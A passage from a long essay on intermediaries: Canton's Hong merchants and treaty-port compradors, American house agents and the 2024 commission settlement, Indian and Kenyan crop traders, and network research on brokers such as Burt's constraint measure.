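The sultan let European governments train their own interpreters in Istanbul, but China's Qing emperors preferred to keep foreign merchants dependent on Chinese intermediaries. From the late 1750s they confined almost all European trade to one port, Canton (now Guangzhou). Foreigners there had no right to learn Chinese and could do business only with state-licensed merchants. Macartney failed to get these terms relaxed in 1793, and they lasted until Britain won the First Opium War in 1842.

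Foreigners called the licensed traders Hong merchants, from the Chinese word for a trading firm. Their monopoly made a few of them very rich. In exchange, the state held them responsible for the foreigners' taxes and conduct. From 1780, it also held them responsible for each other's foreign debts, which ruined many of them.

### How a ship traded at Canton

Foreign ships anchored at Whampoa, downriver from Canton, where officials measured them for tax. The head of customs, whom foreigners called the Hoppo, assigned each ship to a Hong merchant, usually in order of seniority. As Grant explains in *The Chinese cornerstone of modern banking* (2012), the merchant signed a contract to "secure" the ship. This made him liable for its import and export duties, and officials could fine or imprison him if its crew broke the rules. No ship could open its hatches until a merchant had secured it, according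 to *China 1729-1831*, a summary of early newspaper reports.

The captain could sell his cargo to any Hong merchant, but the one who had stood surety for the ship customarily received $700 for his expenses and risk. A licensed linguist interpreted in pidgin English and carried petitions to the officials. A licensed comprador (Portuguese for "buyer") bought provisions. Foreign traders lived on the waterfront in buildings that the Hong merchants owned. After a season of four or five months, they had to leave for Macao or go home.

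The cooks, porters and guards also watched the foreigners. The comprador collected their news and passed it to the linguist, who told the officials. This gave the officials a source of information besides the Hong merchants, whereas a French commandant in West Africa often had no second source.

A hong merchant's licence usually cost between $30,000 and $80,000, which the Hoppo, the governor-general and other officials shared. Merchants paid because only licence holders could legally sell tea, the main export, to foreigners. Shopkeepers could sell them only lesser goods such as porcelain and silk cloth.

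### The man who helped James Flint

The East India Company, which ran most of Britain's trade with China, thought the duties and official charges at Canton too high. In 1757 and 1758 it tried to trade at Ningbo, further north, but the emperor closed that port to Europeans. The Company then decided to complain to him directly in a petition written in formal Chinese, which it gave to James Flint, one of the few Englishmen who could speak the language. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *James Flint*, a ship's captain had left him in China when he was a boy to learn it. In July 1759 Flint sailed to Tianjin, about seventy miles from Beijing, and handed the petition to the local officials.

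Two days after Flint handed over the petition, the Qianlong emperor ordered the Hoppo's removal and sent senior officials to Canton, where they found the Hoppo guilty of corruption. The officials also had orders to find out who had written the petition's Chinese text. They identified Liu Yabian, a small trader from Sichuan who owed the Company money, and the government publicly executed him that December. It imprisoned Flint at Macao for three years and then banished him. According to Language Log's *Death to Chinese language teachers*, the court also blamed Liu for teaching Flint Chinese for money.

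The emperor had learned something true that his own officials had not told him, yet he punished the people who had made this possible. New regulations in 1760 forbade foreigners to send messages inland, find out prices there, or employ any Chinese except the licensed linguists and compradors. Officials also enforced an older rule against foreigners studying Chinese. A foreigner who obeyed could not tell how much of the price of his tea was the Hong merchant's margin. Grant thinks the bans on learning Chinese and collecting prices were fairly easy to evade, but Liu's death must have put off many potential teachers.

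Foreigners had also helped to block information. A Hong merchant named Tan Hunqua had repeatedly tried to tell the English and Dutch companies in Europe that their own men at Canton were overpaying other merchants and taking kickbacks. In 1731, at the foreigners' request, the Hoppo banned Hong merchants from writing to Europe. The ban protected the companies' representatives from the directors they served.

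### Answering for each other's debts

Many Hong merchants had too little capital for the trade and borrowed from foreigners, often at 16 to 20 per cent a year. The regulations of 1760 made such loans illegal. Officials repeated the ban for decades, but they never punished foreign lenders for breaking it and instead collected the debts for them.

In 1776 the governor reported to the emperor that he had punished Wayqua, a merchant who owed the East India Company about $16,000, as an ordinary bad debtor. The emperor ruled that Wayqua had committed the much graver crime of cheating foreigners and would be banished to Ili, in the far west, if he did not pay within a year. The court worried about unpaid foreigners because it believed that similar debts had once provoked pirate raids from Japan. Wayqua died in prison, probably from beatings. His relatives paid half the debt. Local officials had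 to pay the rest from their salaries, then recovered the money from the other Hong merchants.

This encouraged creditors with much larger claims. In 1779 British lenders in Madras promised an admiral a tenth of whatever he could collect, and he sent a frigate to Canton. The Company's own staff there begged its captain not to press the claims, fearing that he would bankrupt the debtors and damage the trade. British creditors wanted about $4.3 million. Officials cut this to about a fifth, mainly by applying a Chinese rule that interest could never exceed the original loan and by rejecting claims that creditors had made too late. They banished two debtors, Yngshaw and Kewshaw, to Ili. (In 1795 officials in Ili reported that the exiled merchants, being literate, were keeping the books in the government's boatyards.)

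That left about $833,000, which the officials wanted the surviving Hong merchants to pay. Four of them still had substantial businesses. The Hoppo ordered the four to his office every day and kept them waiting from morning to night without seeing them, while his deputy threatened to put chains around their necks. The four merchants offered to give up their licences, but eventually agreed to guarantee the foreign debts of any guild member who failed, and the officials agreed to a new tax on trade to help pay for it. The merchants cleared the debts of 1780 in ten yearly instalments, without interest.

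The guarantee gave foreigners less reason to ask whether a Hong merchant was sound before lending to him. They could still lose money if he failed, because a lender who could earn 16 per cent elsewhere would value ten interest-free instalments at about half their face value. But later creditors got better terms. According to *Years of Rebound and Opium, 1815-1828*, the guild had three years to pay the foreign debts of Conseequa, who failed in 1823, and five years to pay those of Pacqua, who failed in 1826. At the same rate of interest, those instalments were worth about 75 and 65 per cent of face value.

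Debts also spread from one merchant to the next. Beau Khequa died insolvent in 1758, and magistrates made his occasional partner Sweetia liable for half of what he owed. Sweetia died three years later, and his successor, Yngshaw, inherited the debt. This debt helped bring about the failure of Yngshaw's firm in 1780, when his foreign debts passed to the whole guild.

The state had licensed the Hong merchants to control foreigners, but many of the merchants came partly under foreign control through debt. In 1815 the senior officials at Canton told the emperor that only three or four of the ten Hong merchants were really rich. The rest owed money to foreigners, who could therefore influence the prices the merchants set, at the expense of suppliers from other provinces. Those suppliers had no say in the choice of intermediary and probably could not tell why he offered them so little.

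*The Chinese cornerstone of modern banking* shows that New York's legislators modeled the state's Safety Fund law of 1829, the first to insure bank deposits, on the Canton guarantee.

### Houqua and his colleagues

The most successful Hong merchant was Wu Bingjian (1769–1843), whom foreigners called Houqua. Wong (2016) describes his connections in India, America and Britain, and rejects the view that Chinese merchants of his time were victims of Western traders and their own government. According to the index of Wong's book, the American merchant John Murray Forbes managed Houqua's overseas investments. Money in America was presumably harder for officials at Canton to reach.

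In 1826 Houqua paid $500,000 to transfer his licence to his son, more than half the sum that had overwhelmed the whole guild in 1780. Few others could have raised the money, but the payment shows how little freedom he had, since leaving the trade was almost impossible. Another rich merchant, Puankhequa II, is said to have paid the same amount in 1807 for permission to retire, but the authorities later withdrew that permission.

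Officials had many other ways to take money from the merchants. They were fond of "singsongs", the musical boxes and mechanical clocks that they sent to Beijing as presents. The Hoppo made the merchant who had secured the ship buy them, and sometimes paid him only a quarter of the cost. In 1754 four merchants refused to secure English ships with singsongs on board. Officials also made money from licences. Thirty men served as Hoppo between 1760 and 1843, and six of them issued 29 of the 36 new licences. Many of the six had arrived in Canton in debt.

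Some merchants had enough influence to use officials against their rivals. The first Puankhequa helped create a price-fixing guild in 1760 and became its head. In 1771 the East India Company gave him 100,000 taels (about $139,000), which he used to persuade the governor-general to dissolve the guild. Tea became cheaper, but each merchant had to face the officials' demands alone. In 1780 Puankhequa reportedly paid officials to speed up the cases against two debtors, Yngshaw and Kewshaw, so that he could buy their property cheaply. Another debtor, Munqua, tried to stab him.

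Foreigners could collect debts from Hong merchants through Chinese officials, but Hong merchants had no such help in collecting from foreigners. Conseequa got stuck in lawsuits against American debtors and petitioned President Madison for help in 1814. Tea buyers also assumed that if tea did not fetch the usual price in Europe, it had been bad when packed, and they expected a refund, sometimes years later. A merchant in Canton could hardly check what had happened to his tea in London.

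Between 1777 and 1828 the government ordered at least eleven Hong merchants banished to Ili. Wong's account is persuasive for Houqua, who had enough capital to survive when other merchants failed. But for a merchant who had borrowed to buy his licence and first season's tea, the monopoly often meant debt he could not escape.

### What a comprador guaranteed

The Treaty of Nanjing ended the Hong merchants' monopoly in 1842 and opened four more ports to British trade. Foreign firms could now deal with any Chinese merchant, but few of their staff could speak to one or judge whether he would pay. The firms turned to compradors, whose job grew far beyond buying provisions. A comprador hired and supervised a firm's Chinese staff, looked after its cash, found customers and vouched for them. He sometimes took the firm's money or opium inland to buy tea and silk. Cox and Chan (2000), in *The changing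 nature of Sino-foreign business relationships, 1842-1941*, call his office a "firm within a firm" because its staff answered to him, not the foreigners.

The American merchant Augustine Heard Jr. admitted that a foreigner had "no means of ascertaining the character of his Chinese servants". He relied on the comprador to choose them and to answer for their honesty, as Hao notes in *A “New Class” in China's Treaty Ports* (1970). The comprador also answered for customers, and paid if a cloth dealer he had vouched for bought on credit and went bankrupt. Foreign banks lent to small Chinese banks on the same basis.

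A comprador received a salary and a commission on the business he brought in. The salary mattered partly because it gave him the protection of a foreign employer. In return, he usually had to provide security of around $5,000 and a personal guarantor, who was often another comprador. Wong Kong, a comprador in Hong Kong, arranged in his will for trustees to stand surety for up to $5,000 for any son who became a comprador.

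Relatives and men from the same district guaranteed each other. This made sense because they knew far more about a candidate than the firm did, but it also kept outsiders from competing for the work. All 24 compradors Heard's firm employed in the 1850s and 1860s were Cantonese.

When a comprador failed, his guarantor could suffer badly. Zheng Guanying, the first Shanghai comprador of the British firm Butterfield & Swire, guaranteed his successor, Yang Guixuan, a man from his home district. When Yang defaulted, Swire pursued Zheng for the money, and in 1885 Zheng was held in Hong Kong over the debt.

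These guarantees protected a firm against losses it could see, but not against the profits its comprador secretly made at its expense, which foreigners called "squeeze". Most contracts forbade the comprador to trade on his own account without permission. Cox and Chan point out that this rule was hard to enforce and could backfire, because the most useful compradors already had businesses and connections of their own.

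### Tong King-sing

Tong King-sing (1832–1892) went to school in Hong Kong and worked as an interpreter for the Chinese customs service. In 1863, on the recommendation of a man from his home district, he became comprador in Shanghai to Jardine, Matheson & Co., one of the biggest British trading firms. While he worked for Jardine's, he invested in shipping and insurance companies, including some associated with the firm.

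In 1873 Tong left to run the China Merchants' Steam Navigation Company, which the statesman Li Hongzhang had set up to compete with foreign shipping lines. Tong had learned the business partly at Jardine's, a British competitor. His brother Tong Mow-chee, whom he had guaranteed as Jardine's comprador at Tianjin, took over his post in Shanghai and kept it until 1897, so the brothers worked for rival companies for years.

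Jardine's evidently thought the family's connections worth the risk. According to Hao, the Tongs held the post for about half a century. A firm that dismissed them would have had to find someone else Chinese merchants trusted, and that person would have known little about its old customers. Tong King-sing developed the Kaiping coal mines for the government from 1877.

### Sugar, sugar water and sacks

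*Compradors, Firm Architecture and the 'Reinvention' of British Trading Companies* (Cox, Huang and Metcalfe, 2003) shows how a comprador could profit from a firm's ignorance of its own market. Swire opened a sugar refinery in Hong Kong in 1884, and its comprador there, Mok Chou Cheung, sold much of the sugar. His son Mok Ying Kui, who worked in the comprador's office, later described the methods in a memoir.

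When demand for sugar was strong, the elder Mok bought it from the refinery through companies with other names and resold it at a much higher price. When demand was weak, he usually acted only as Swire's agent and took his commission. He therefore took much of the gain from rising prices and left Swire with most of the risk of falling prices.

He did much the same with a by-product called sugar water, which was used to make rice wine and soy sauce. When buyers in Canton boycotted it to force the price down, Mok used this to get a 20 per cent price cut from Swire. He bought all the sugar water himself at the lower price and sold it at the market price, while building a network of new dealers to defeat the boycott. His position resembled that of the go-between in the horse sale, because Swire could not easily find out what the buyers in Canton would pay.

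He also owned a company that sold sacks to the refinery at inflated prices. Another son, Mok Kan Sang, succeeded him as comprador, and Swire later claimed HK$800,000 from Mok Kan Sang for sacks bought above the market price between 1920 and 1925. They settled for HK$250,000 in 1929. According to the memoir, Mok Kan Sang had made HK$5–6 million from sugar when prices soared after the First World War. That figure is hard to check because the firm's archive contains little about such dealings, but the dispute over the sacks makes the general picture believable.

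In 1921 Swire's Shanghai office suspected that its comprador, Chun Shut Kai, was making 25 per cent on the labourers he hired while reporting 10 per cent, but could not prove it. The London office was content as long as the refinery did well, and replied that there was "no earthly reason why he should not prosper with it". The firm kept its refining methods secret from the comprador, which protected it against his becoming a competitor, but not against his knowing the customers better than it did.

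### Doing without a comprador

The Japanese trading company Mitsui abolished the comprador's post at its Shanghai branch in July 1899. It relied at first on employees who had learned the trade on the job and had become managers for particular goods. Cox and colleagues repeat the usual explanation, that Mitsui had trained its own staff to speak Chinese. *Abolishment of the comprador system* (Yamafuji, 2009) shows that the trainees were still studying at the time, because the training schemes had started in April 1898 and January 1899.

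Other branches followed, at Tianjin in 1900, Taipei in 1901 and Hong Kong in 1902, according to Yamafuji's *Organization and Credit Risk Management*. Mitsui saved the comprador's salary and commission and found more trading partners. Language training may well have helped it manage without compradors in later years. But Mitsui still needed Chinese intermediaries, and it hired Chinese salesmen and managers directly, as Wu Qi (2018) explains in an article on the company's Chinese employees. These men handled money-changing, expanded the business beyond the treaty ports and helped Mitsui cope with boycotts of Japanese goods.

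Swire moved more slowly. In 1906 it began appointing its own sugar agents in Manchuria, who worked on commission and could sell only Swire's sugar. European inspectors visited them to check stocks and money. Sales through Swire's agents rose from about 26,500 piculs (a picul is about 60 kilograms) in 1908 to over a million in 1922, and by 1924 the firm had 199 main agencies in China. This system only partly bypassed the compradors, because the inspectors needed interpreters and the Mok family continued to guarantee many of the agents' debts.

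Swire took a cleverer approach in 1922, when it began selling sugar candy in small cartons. It printed the retail price on each one, reasoning that nobody would pay 11 cents for a carton marked 10. This left the comprador much less room to add a hidden margin. Swire also gave Chun Shut Kai a quarter of the net profit instead of a commission on sales. Under a commission he had no reason to care what packing cost, but now each extra dollar of cost reduced his share by 25 cents. He would still have gained by inflating a bill if he kept more than a quarter of the excess, so Swire had Europeans supervise the packing.

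After the dispute over the sacks, Swire took most of its business away from the Hong Kong comprador's office. Mok Kan Sang resigned in 1931 and the firm closed the office, but it made his brother Mok Ying Kui, the author of the memoir, its Chinese sugar manager. From 1932 it turned other compradors into managers too. Their contracts changed little except on the most important point, which was who bore the loss if a customer failed to pay. A comprador had to make it good, while a manager only had to "mediate whole-heartedly". Swire gave up this guarantee in exchange for more control, and the clerks now worked for it directly.

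Other companies went into partnership with their intermediaries. Liu Hongsheng built up the market around Shanghai for the Kailan Mining Administration, an Anglo-Belgian coal business, and became a powerful coal dealer himself. Kailan set up a joint sales company with him in 1925. British-American Tobacco tried joint ventures with two of its Chinese collaborators. According to Cox and Chan, one failed and the other was a phenomenal success. A partner had less reason to hide profits, because he was entitled to a share of them.

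### Whom did compradors serve?

In twentieth-century China, "comprador" became an insult for someone who served foreign interests against his own country. Compradors had indeed helped foreign firms sell goods and lend money in places where those firms could do little on their own. They also invested in the firms' ventures, supplying about a fifth of the capital of the British and American steamship companies founded in China between 1862 and 1875.

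But foreign traders gained less from this than the insult implies. Jardine's gave up much of its direct trading in the 1870s and turned to shipping and finance. Swire lost money on trade for most of the last thirty years of the nineteenth century and abandoned it in 1902, keeping its ships and refinery. Cox and Chan cite an argument that the profits of Anglo-Chinese trade shifted decisively to the Chinese side after 1870, as compradors gained control of the networks that supplied exports and distributed imports.

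Much of that money went into Chinese industry. Compradors put up more than half the capital of the Chinese-owned steamship companies founded between 1871 and 1893, about twice as much as they had put into the foreign ones. The comparison is a little unfair, because there were no Chinese steamship companies to invest in during the 1860s. Still, compradors invested quickly once the companies existed, and they understood the business better than most Chinese merchants did.

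The compradors seem to have cared most about their own fortunes. Xu Run, a former comprador who went into business for himself in 1868, was worth about 3.4 million taels by 1883. Nearly two-thirds was in Shanghai land and only about an eighth in company shares, although he was one of the best-known investors in modern Chinese enterprise. But compradors could also be public-spirited. Hao credits Zheng Guanying, who left Swire in 1881, with proposing a parliament to the Chinese government in 1884, several years before other reformers did.

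## House agents and crop traders: measuring what an intermediary's knowledge is worth

Swire suspected in 1921 that its Shanghai comprador was taking more than he reported, but it had no honest comprador to compare him with. The American housing market offers such a comparison, because estate agents sometimes sell their own houses. An agent knows the market equally well whether she is selling a client's house or her own, but she keeps most of the price only when the house is hers.

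In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, Levitt and Syverson (2008) studied nearly 100,000 house sales in the suburbs of Chicago. Agents must disclose when a house they are selling is their own, so Levitt and Syverson could identify more than 3,000 such houses from the listings. After accounting for location, size and features, they found that agents' own houses sold for 3.7 per cent more than clients' houses and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

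### Why an agent would hurry a client

Suppose a client has an offer of $300,000 and would probably get $310,000 by waiting another ten days. The usual commission in America is about 6 per cent of the price. Half goes to the buyer's side, and the seller's agent typically splits the other half with her firm, which leaves her with 1.5 per cent. If the client waits and gets the higher price, he gains $9,400 after commission and the agent gains $150. To earn that $150, she has to show and advertise the house for another ten days, and the first buyer may walk away. She does better if the client accepts now, and she can encourage him to do so without lying, just by calling a fair offer a good one. If the house were her own, she would keep more than $9,000 of the extra money, so she would wait.

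The client loses far more than the agent gains. Nearly all of what the client loses goes to the buyer, who pays $10,000 less for the house.

The client could narrow the gap by paying the agent $2,500 plus a fifth of anything above $290,000. The agent would still earn $4,500 at a price of $300,000, but waiting would now bring her another $2,000. However, someone has to choose the threshold, and the agent, who knows better than the client what the house is worth, has an incentive to suggest a low one.

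### Fresh paint or inside knowledge

Agents' own houses might sell for more because they are nicer. Levitt and Syverson tried to allow for this with a list of 61 words and phrases from the listings. Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, used a statistical method to pick out about 600 words and phrases each for Atlanta and Phoenix that helped to predict either the price or whether an agent owned the house. Before they accounted for this text, agents' houses sold for 3 to 4 per cent more, much as in Chicago. When they included it, the premium fell to 1.7 per cent in Phoenix and was no longer statistically significant in Atlanta.

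The phrases most typical of agents' own houses described cheap improvements such as new paint and appliances. Liu and colleagues conclude that earlier studies had attributed to agents' better information an effect that came from their houses being better kept, and that agents do not necessarily exploit their clients.

The result seriously weakens the 3.7 per cent figure, but it may overcorrect. Clients pay agents partly for knowing which repairs are worth making before a sale. If agents paint their own houses but do not advise their clients to do the same, a study that compares painted houses only with other painted houses misses some of the distortion. The listings do not show whether clients received this advice and ignored it.

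Agents may also be more patient than other people, or under less pressure to move. Patience could explain the extra days, but it explains the price less convincingly. On a $300,000 house, an extra 3.7 per cent for 9.5 more days is nearly $1,200 a day, while interest at 6 per cent would cost the owner about $50 a day. Most sellers would accept that trade if they knew about it, even allowing for the risk that no better offer came. Levitt and Syverson also found a larger gap where agents had a greater advantage in information, a pattern that patience does not obviously explain.

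### Commissions after the 2024 settlement

The commission is agreed pay, so it is not part of the agent's margin, but many clients know little about it. Banerjee and Paciorek (2025), in *Commissions and Omissions*, cite surveys in which almost half of buyers and sellers did not know what their agent received, and more than a third did not know that they could negotiate.

Until 2024 the seller normally paid both agents, and the seller's agent advertised the buyer's agent's commission rate in the local database of houses for sale. The buyer's agent therefore earned slightly more when her client paid a higher price. If she talked the price down by $10,000, she earned $150 less. In March 2024 the National Association of Realtors, the agents' trade body, agreed to pay $418 million to settle lawsuits by sellers, and to change its rules. Agents may no longer advertise the buyer's agent's rate in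 the database, and buyers must sign an agreement that states what their agent will earn.

Most of the evidence so far shows little change in commissions. Axios' *Why broker fees have barely changed since the big settlement* (2025) reports one trade survey in which total commissions fell from 5.64 to 4.96 per cent, but also figures from the brokerage Redfin that hardly moved. The other data sets that The Real Deal (2025) compared in March 2025 showed falls of about 2 per cent at most, which would take a rate of 2.7 per cent down to 2.65. By that summer, buyers' agents averaged 2.52 per cent on houses under $500,000, slightly more than a year earlier (The Real Deal, 2025).

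Two consumer researchers, Brobeck and Gilch, had mystery shoppers ask agents for their rates. HousingWire reports that the share quoting 3 per cent rose from 40 to 64 per cent, and that some agents told the shoppers they did not need to sign anything before a first viewing. The Consumer Federation of America and the National Urban League also found no significant fall in rates when they surveyed 223 housing counsellors (Real Estate News, 2026), but the counsellors answered in the summer of 2025, only a year after the rules changed. The clearest change may be that more buyers now do without an agent, as Burdick (2025) reports in *More Unrepresented Buyers, More Experienced Agents*.

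Banerjee and Paciorek had reason to expect little change. They identified fifteen states that already required written agreements with buyers, most since the 1990s, and found no significant effect on rates there. Nationally, the average rate for buyers' agents fell only from about 3 per cent in the late 1990s to about 2.7 per cent, even though buyers could by then search for houses online. House prices almost doubled in real terms over the same period, so the fee on a typical sale rose by around three-quarters.

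Sellers have a reason to keep paying the usual commission rate. According to the McCombs School of Business' *Lowering Commissions Can Slow Home Sales*, Hatfield, Barry and Fried studied 265,000 listings from 2021 and 2022 and found evidence that agents steered buyers away from houses whose sellers offered less than the local rate. Those houses sold more slowly. A seller who cuts the rate alone therefore risks a slower sale, even if all sellers would gain by cutting it together.

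Researchers disagree about how much clients would gain from lower commission rates. Grochulski and Wang (2024), in *Real Estate Commissions and Homebuying*, estimate that paying buyers' agents according to their costs would be worth nearly $40 billion a year, partly because buyers who get free viewings look at too many houses. But lower selling costs also make houses more attractive to own. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2024), in *NAR Settlement, House Prices, and Consumer Welfare*, model this effect and find that it raises prices, which hurts first-time buyers.

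### Soybeans in Madhya Pradesh

Knowing the agent's fee has not helped American house buyers much. Soybean farmers in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh benefited more, because they learned the price of their crop and gained another buyer at the same time. Before that, they usually sold their beans to traders at a government-regulated market. A farmer who disliked the price on arrival had already paid for the journey and would have had to pay again to take the beans home.

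In October 2000 the Indian company ITC, which processed soybeans, began opening internet kiosks in villages, where farmers could look up prices before they set out. It also opened warehouses where they could sell to it directly. Goyal (2010), in *Information, Direct Access to Farmers, and Rural Market Performance in Central India*, compared prices before and after the kiosks arrived, using the fact that they reached different districts at different times. Soybean prices in the regulated markets rose by about 1 to 3 per cent, and farmers planted more soy.

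These were the prices that traders paid, so farmers gained even if they never sold to ITC. The traders were probably worse off, since they had to pay more and lost some of their supply to the warehouses. ITC had a stake in the prices too, because it was buying the crop while telling farmers what it was worth. Farmers could check ITC's offer against the old market, but they would lose that protection if the traders disappeared.

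Goyal's study cannot separate the effect of the information from the effect of the new buyer. Other experiments suggest that the buyer mattered more. *Competition and Entry in Agricultural Markets* (Bergquist and Dinerstein, 2020) reports that most trials of giving farmers only price information found no effect. In the one exception it cites, farmers got 5 per cent more for their yams in the first year and nothing extra by the second. Where the information made no difference, either traders were already paying a competitive price, or farmers knew they were being underpaid but had nowhere else to sell.

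### Maize in western Kenya

Bergquist and Dinerstein tested traders in 60 weekly open-air markets where villagers buy maize. A typical market had three or four traders, who parked their trucks side by side and mostly knew each other well. Only 30 per cent admitted to agreeing on prices, and the great majority said they competed hard.

For four weeks at a time, the researchers paid every trader in a market a subsidy on each bag sold. In most markets this was 200 shillings, or 7.5 per cent of the price. If the traders had been competing fiercely, nearly all of it should have reached their customers. Prices fell by only 22 per cent of the subsidy, about 44 shillings a bag. (The study did not measure whether farmers received any of the rest.)

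That figure does not prove collusion, because the amount a seller passes on also depends on how customers respond to a lower price. To measure that response, the researchers offered customers a random discount after they had agreed on a purchase and asked whether they wanted to buy more. They calculated that traders who each looked after their own profits would have passed on about 46 per cent of the subsidy, and traders acting together as a monopolist about 20 per cent. The estimate of customers' behaviour was rough, but just precise enough to rule out ordinary competition.

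They then tried to bring in rivals by offering three traders who had never worked in each market between $49 and $148 for every day they came. Even at the highest rate, only 42 per cent ever accepted, and each new arrival lowered the price by about 1 per cent. Newcomers who already had contacts in the market seem to have joined the existing arrangement, while those without contacts seem to have competed but were less willing to come. These last estimates are imprecise, and the ranges for the two groups overlap.

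For the median trader, 39 per cent of the price was markup over the cost of supplying extra maize. Much of this went on trucks and other fixed costs, and the median trader kept 12 per cent of his takings as profit. A few large traders did much better. Traders took an estimated 82 per cent of the gains from trade with their customers. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Bergquist argued against a crackdown on traders and suggested online marketplaces that would make it easier for new traders to start.

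### Why a few per cent can last

The Kenyan markup is roughly ten times the largest estimate for Chicago. It comes mainly from traders' control of access, since customers have few other places to buy. Secret knowledge matters less, because customers can easily compare traders' prices by walking along the row of trucks. Houses and soybeans give a better idea of what knowledge alone is worth, which seems to be at most a few per cent of the price.

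A loss of a few per cent is very hard for a seller to notice. Suppose the prices of similar houses vary by about 10 per cent around their average, for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. A seller who lost 3.7 per cent each time would need about thirty sales to be reasonably sure that the losses were not bad luck. Liu and colleagues estimate that the average household makes one housing transaction every ten years, so thirty sales would take three centuries. The agent therefore gets no complaints and loses no clients to more patient rivals, so nothing forces her to change.

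Americans bought and sold about $1.5 trillion worth of homes a year over the past decade. If agents' clients lost even the 1.7 per cent that remained in Phoenix on all those sales, they would lose about $25 billion a year, mostly to buyers who did not know they were getting a bargain.

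## What network research has measured about brokers

The maize traders in Kenya profited mainly from their position, a kind of advantage sociologists have studied for more than a century. Georg Simmel, writing in Germany in 1908, described the *tertius gaudens* (Latin for "the third who rejoices"), who gains because two other people are separated or at odds. The go-between in the horse sale was one, because he could keep his 20 only as long as the buyer and seller never compared prices.

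The American sociologist Ronald Burt built on this idea in his 1992 book *Structural Holes* and added a second advantage. People in the same group tend to know the same things and hold the same opinions, so someone with contacts in several groups hears more, and earlier, than someone whose contacts all talk to each other. Network researchers call a person who connects others this way a broker, even if nobody is bargaining.

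### How Burt measures a structural hole

Burt named his measure "constraint". It is high when a person's contacts know each other and low when they do not. For person i, the formula is:

C_i = Σ_j (p_ij + Σ_q p_iq p_qj)²

Here p_ij is the share of i's ties that goes to contact j. The inner sum adds the share that reaches j indirectly through each of i's other contacts, q.

Suppose a woman has three contacts and is equally close to each. If none of them know each other, each has a 1/3 share of her ties. Each share squares to 1/9, and the three squares add up to a constraint of about 0.33. If all three know each other, each also divides their ties equally between her and the other two. Each contact's share is then 1/3 directly plus 2/9 indirectly, through the other two. The total of 5/9 squares to about 0.31, and the three squares add up to a constraint of about 0.93.

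A broker's score rises when she introduces her contacts to each other. The first introduction raises it from 0.33 to 0.61, the second to 0.84 and the third to 0.93. A broker who cares only about her own advantage therefore has a reason to keep people apart, and the first introduction reduces that advantage the most.

The measure also falls as a person's number of contacts rises. Someone with ten contacts who all know each other has no hole to exploit, yet scores about 0.36, almost the same as the woman whose three contacts are strangers to one another. *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning*, an article in Strategy Science, argues that constraint does not capture the three-person structures researchers use it to study, and that earlier findings need reinterpreting.

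### Five roles

Constraint also doesn't depend on which group the broker belongs to. Roger Gould and Roberto Fernandez addressed this in 1989 by dividing brokers into five roles. To assign these roles, LibreTexts' *Brokerage* explains, a researcher finds every case in which something passes from A through B to C, then checks which groups the three belong to.

| Role of B | Who belongs with whom | Example |
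|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | A, B and C are in one group | A Hong merchant who arranges a common tea price between two others in his guild |
| Gatekeeper | B and C are together, A is outside | An embassy that reports a foreign court's answer to its own government |
| Representative | A and B are together, C is outside | The same embassy when it presents its government's requests |
| Consultant | A and C are together, B is outside | A house agent who sells one householder's home to another |
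| Liaison | All three are in different groups | An interpreter from neither side's country |

An interpreter from one of the two countries switches between gatekeeper and representative each time the conversation changes direction. The role also depends on how the researcher divides people into groups. When Li Zibiao put Macartney's requests to the court, he was a gatekeeper if he counts as Chinese, but a representative if he counts as a member of the embassy. A house agent counts as a liaison once the researcher puts buyers and sellers in separate groups.

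"Representative" has a narrower meaning here than usual: a broker who carries messages out of their own group, whether or not they are loyal to it. Some roles do seem to be worth more than others, however. Universitat de València's *Not all bridges are equal* (2025) makes this point about researchers who connect separate groups of colleagues.

### Managers and their ideas

Burt (2004), in *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, studied 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company. In an online survey, he asked them each to name one change that would improve the supply chain and the people they discussed such matters with. Two senior managers then rated the 455 respondents' ideas from one to five without knowing whose they were.

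The company had many structural holes. Only 15 of the 514 links among its 89 most senior supply-chain people ran directly between business units. Ideas from the least constrained third of managers had an average rating of 2.4, and both judges dismissed 14 per cent of them. Ideas from the most constrained third averaged 1.5, and the judges dismissed 43 per cent. One judge said he had not rated ideas that were "too local in nature, incomprehensible, vague, or too whiny". Once Burt accounted for constraint, a manager's rank, age and education no longer helped predict the rating.

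Brokers also did better in their careers. Burt multiplies constraint by 100, and brokers have low scores. Managers who scored about 10 had a 68 per cent chance of a promotion or an above-average pay rise in the following year, compared with 28 per cent for those who scored 100. An executive who scored 20 points lower than a comparable colleague earned about $14,000 more. Among managers in the two lowest ranks, constraint made no clear difference to salary.

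It is hard to say how much of this the networks caused. Burt writes that the association "cannot be causal", because a network is only a setting in which people act. Success may also create ties, since colleagues seek out someone who is doing well. The promotions came after the survey, which weakens that explanation, but a manager on the way up may already have attracted more contacts. The ratings may also be biased, because both judges ran large business units and may have liked ideas for joining units together. Burt thinks this bias is unlikely to explain the result but says only an experiment could settle it.

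The brokers in this company also connected people less than one might expect. Most managers who discussed their idea took it to colleagues they were already close to, and only 16 tried to gather support for it. Burt suspects that people talked about their ideas mainly to show competence and entertain familiar colleagues.

Later work mostly supports the link between brokerage and success. Baer, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *The social network side of individual innovation*, combined earlier studies and found that brokerage had a stronger positive relation to innovation than any other feature of people's networks. Nezami, Chisam and Palmatier (2024), in *Network Centrality and Firm Performance*, pooled 1,699 results from 147 studies and found that firms in central positions, including those that often lay on the path between others, performed better on average. Pooling studies makes chance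 a less likely explanation, but it cannot show whether the position or the success came first.

In March 2026, Tortoriello, Soda and Gomez-Solorzano reported in *How individual performance increases combining different relational networks* that being a broker is not enough, because there are different kinds of informal relationships at work. They also reported that brokers are more exposed to stress, ambiguity and isolation. Brokers can also lose their positions through no fault of their own. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Innovator Networks Within the Firm and the Quality of Innovation* describes research on more than 28,000 people who submitted ideas at an IT services company, and reports that remote work significantly disrupted their networks.

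All these studies measure how well the broker does, but not whether the people on either side lose, which is what matters in a bargain. A manager who carries a good idea from one division to another may leave everyone better off and deserve the higher salary. Burt also cites evidence that brokerage benefits the broker in organised crime and fraud.

### If everyone wants to be a broker

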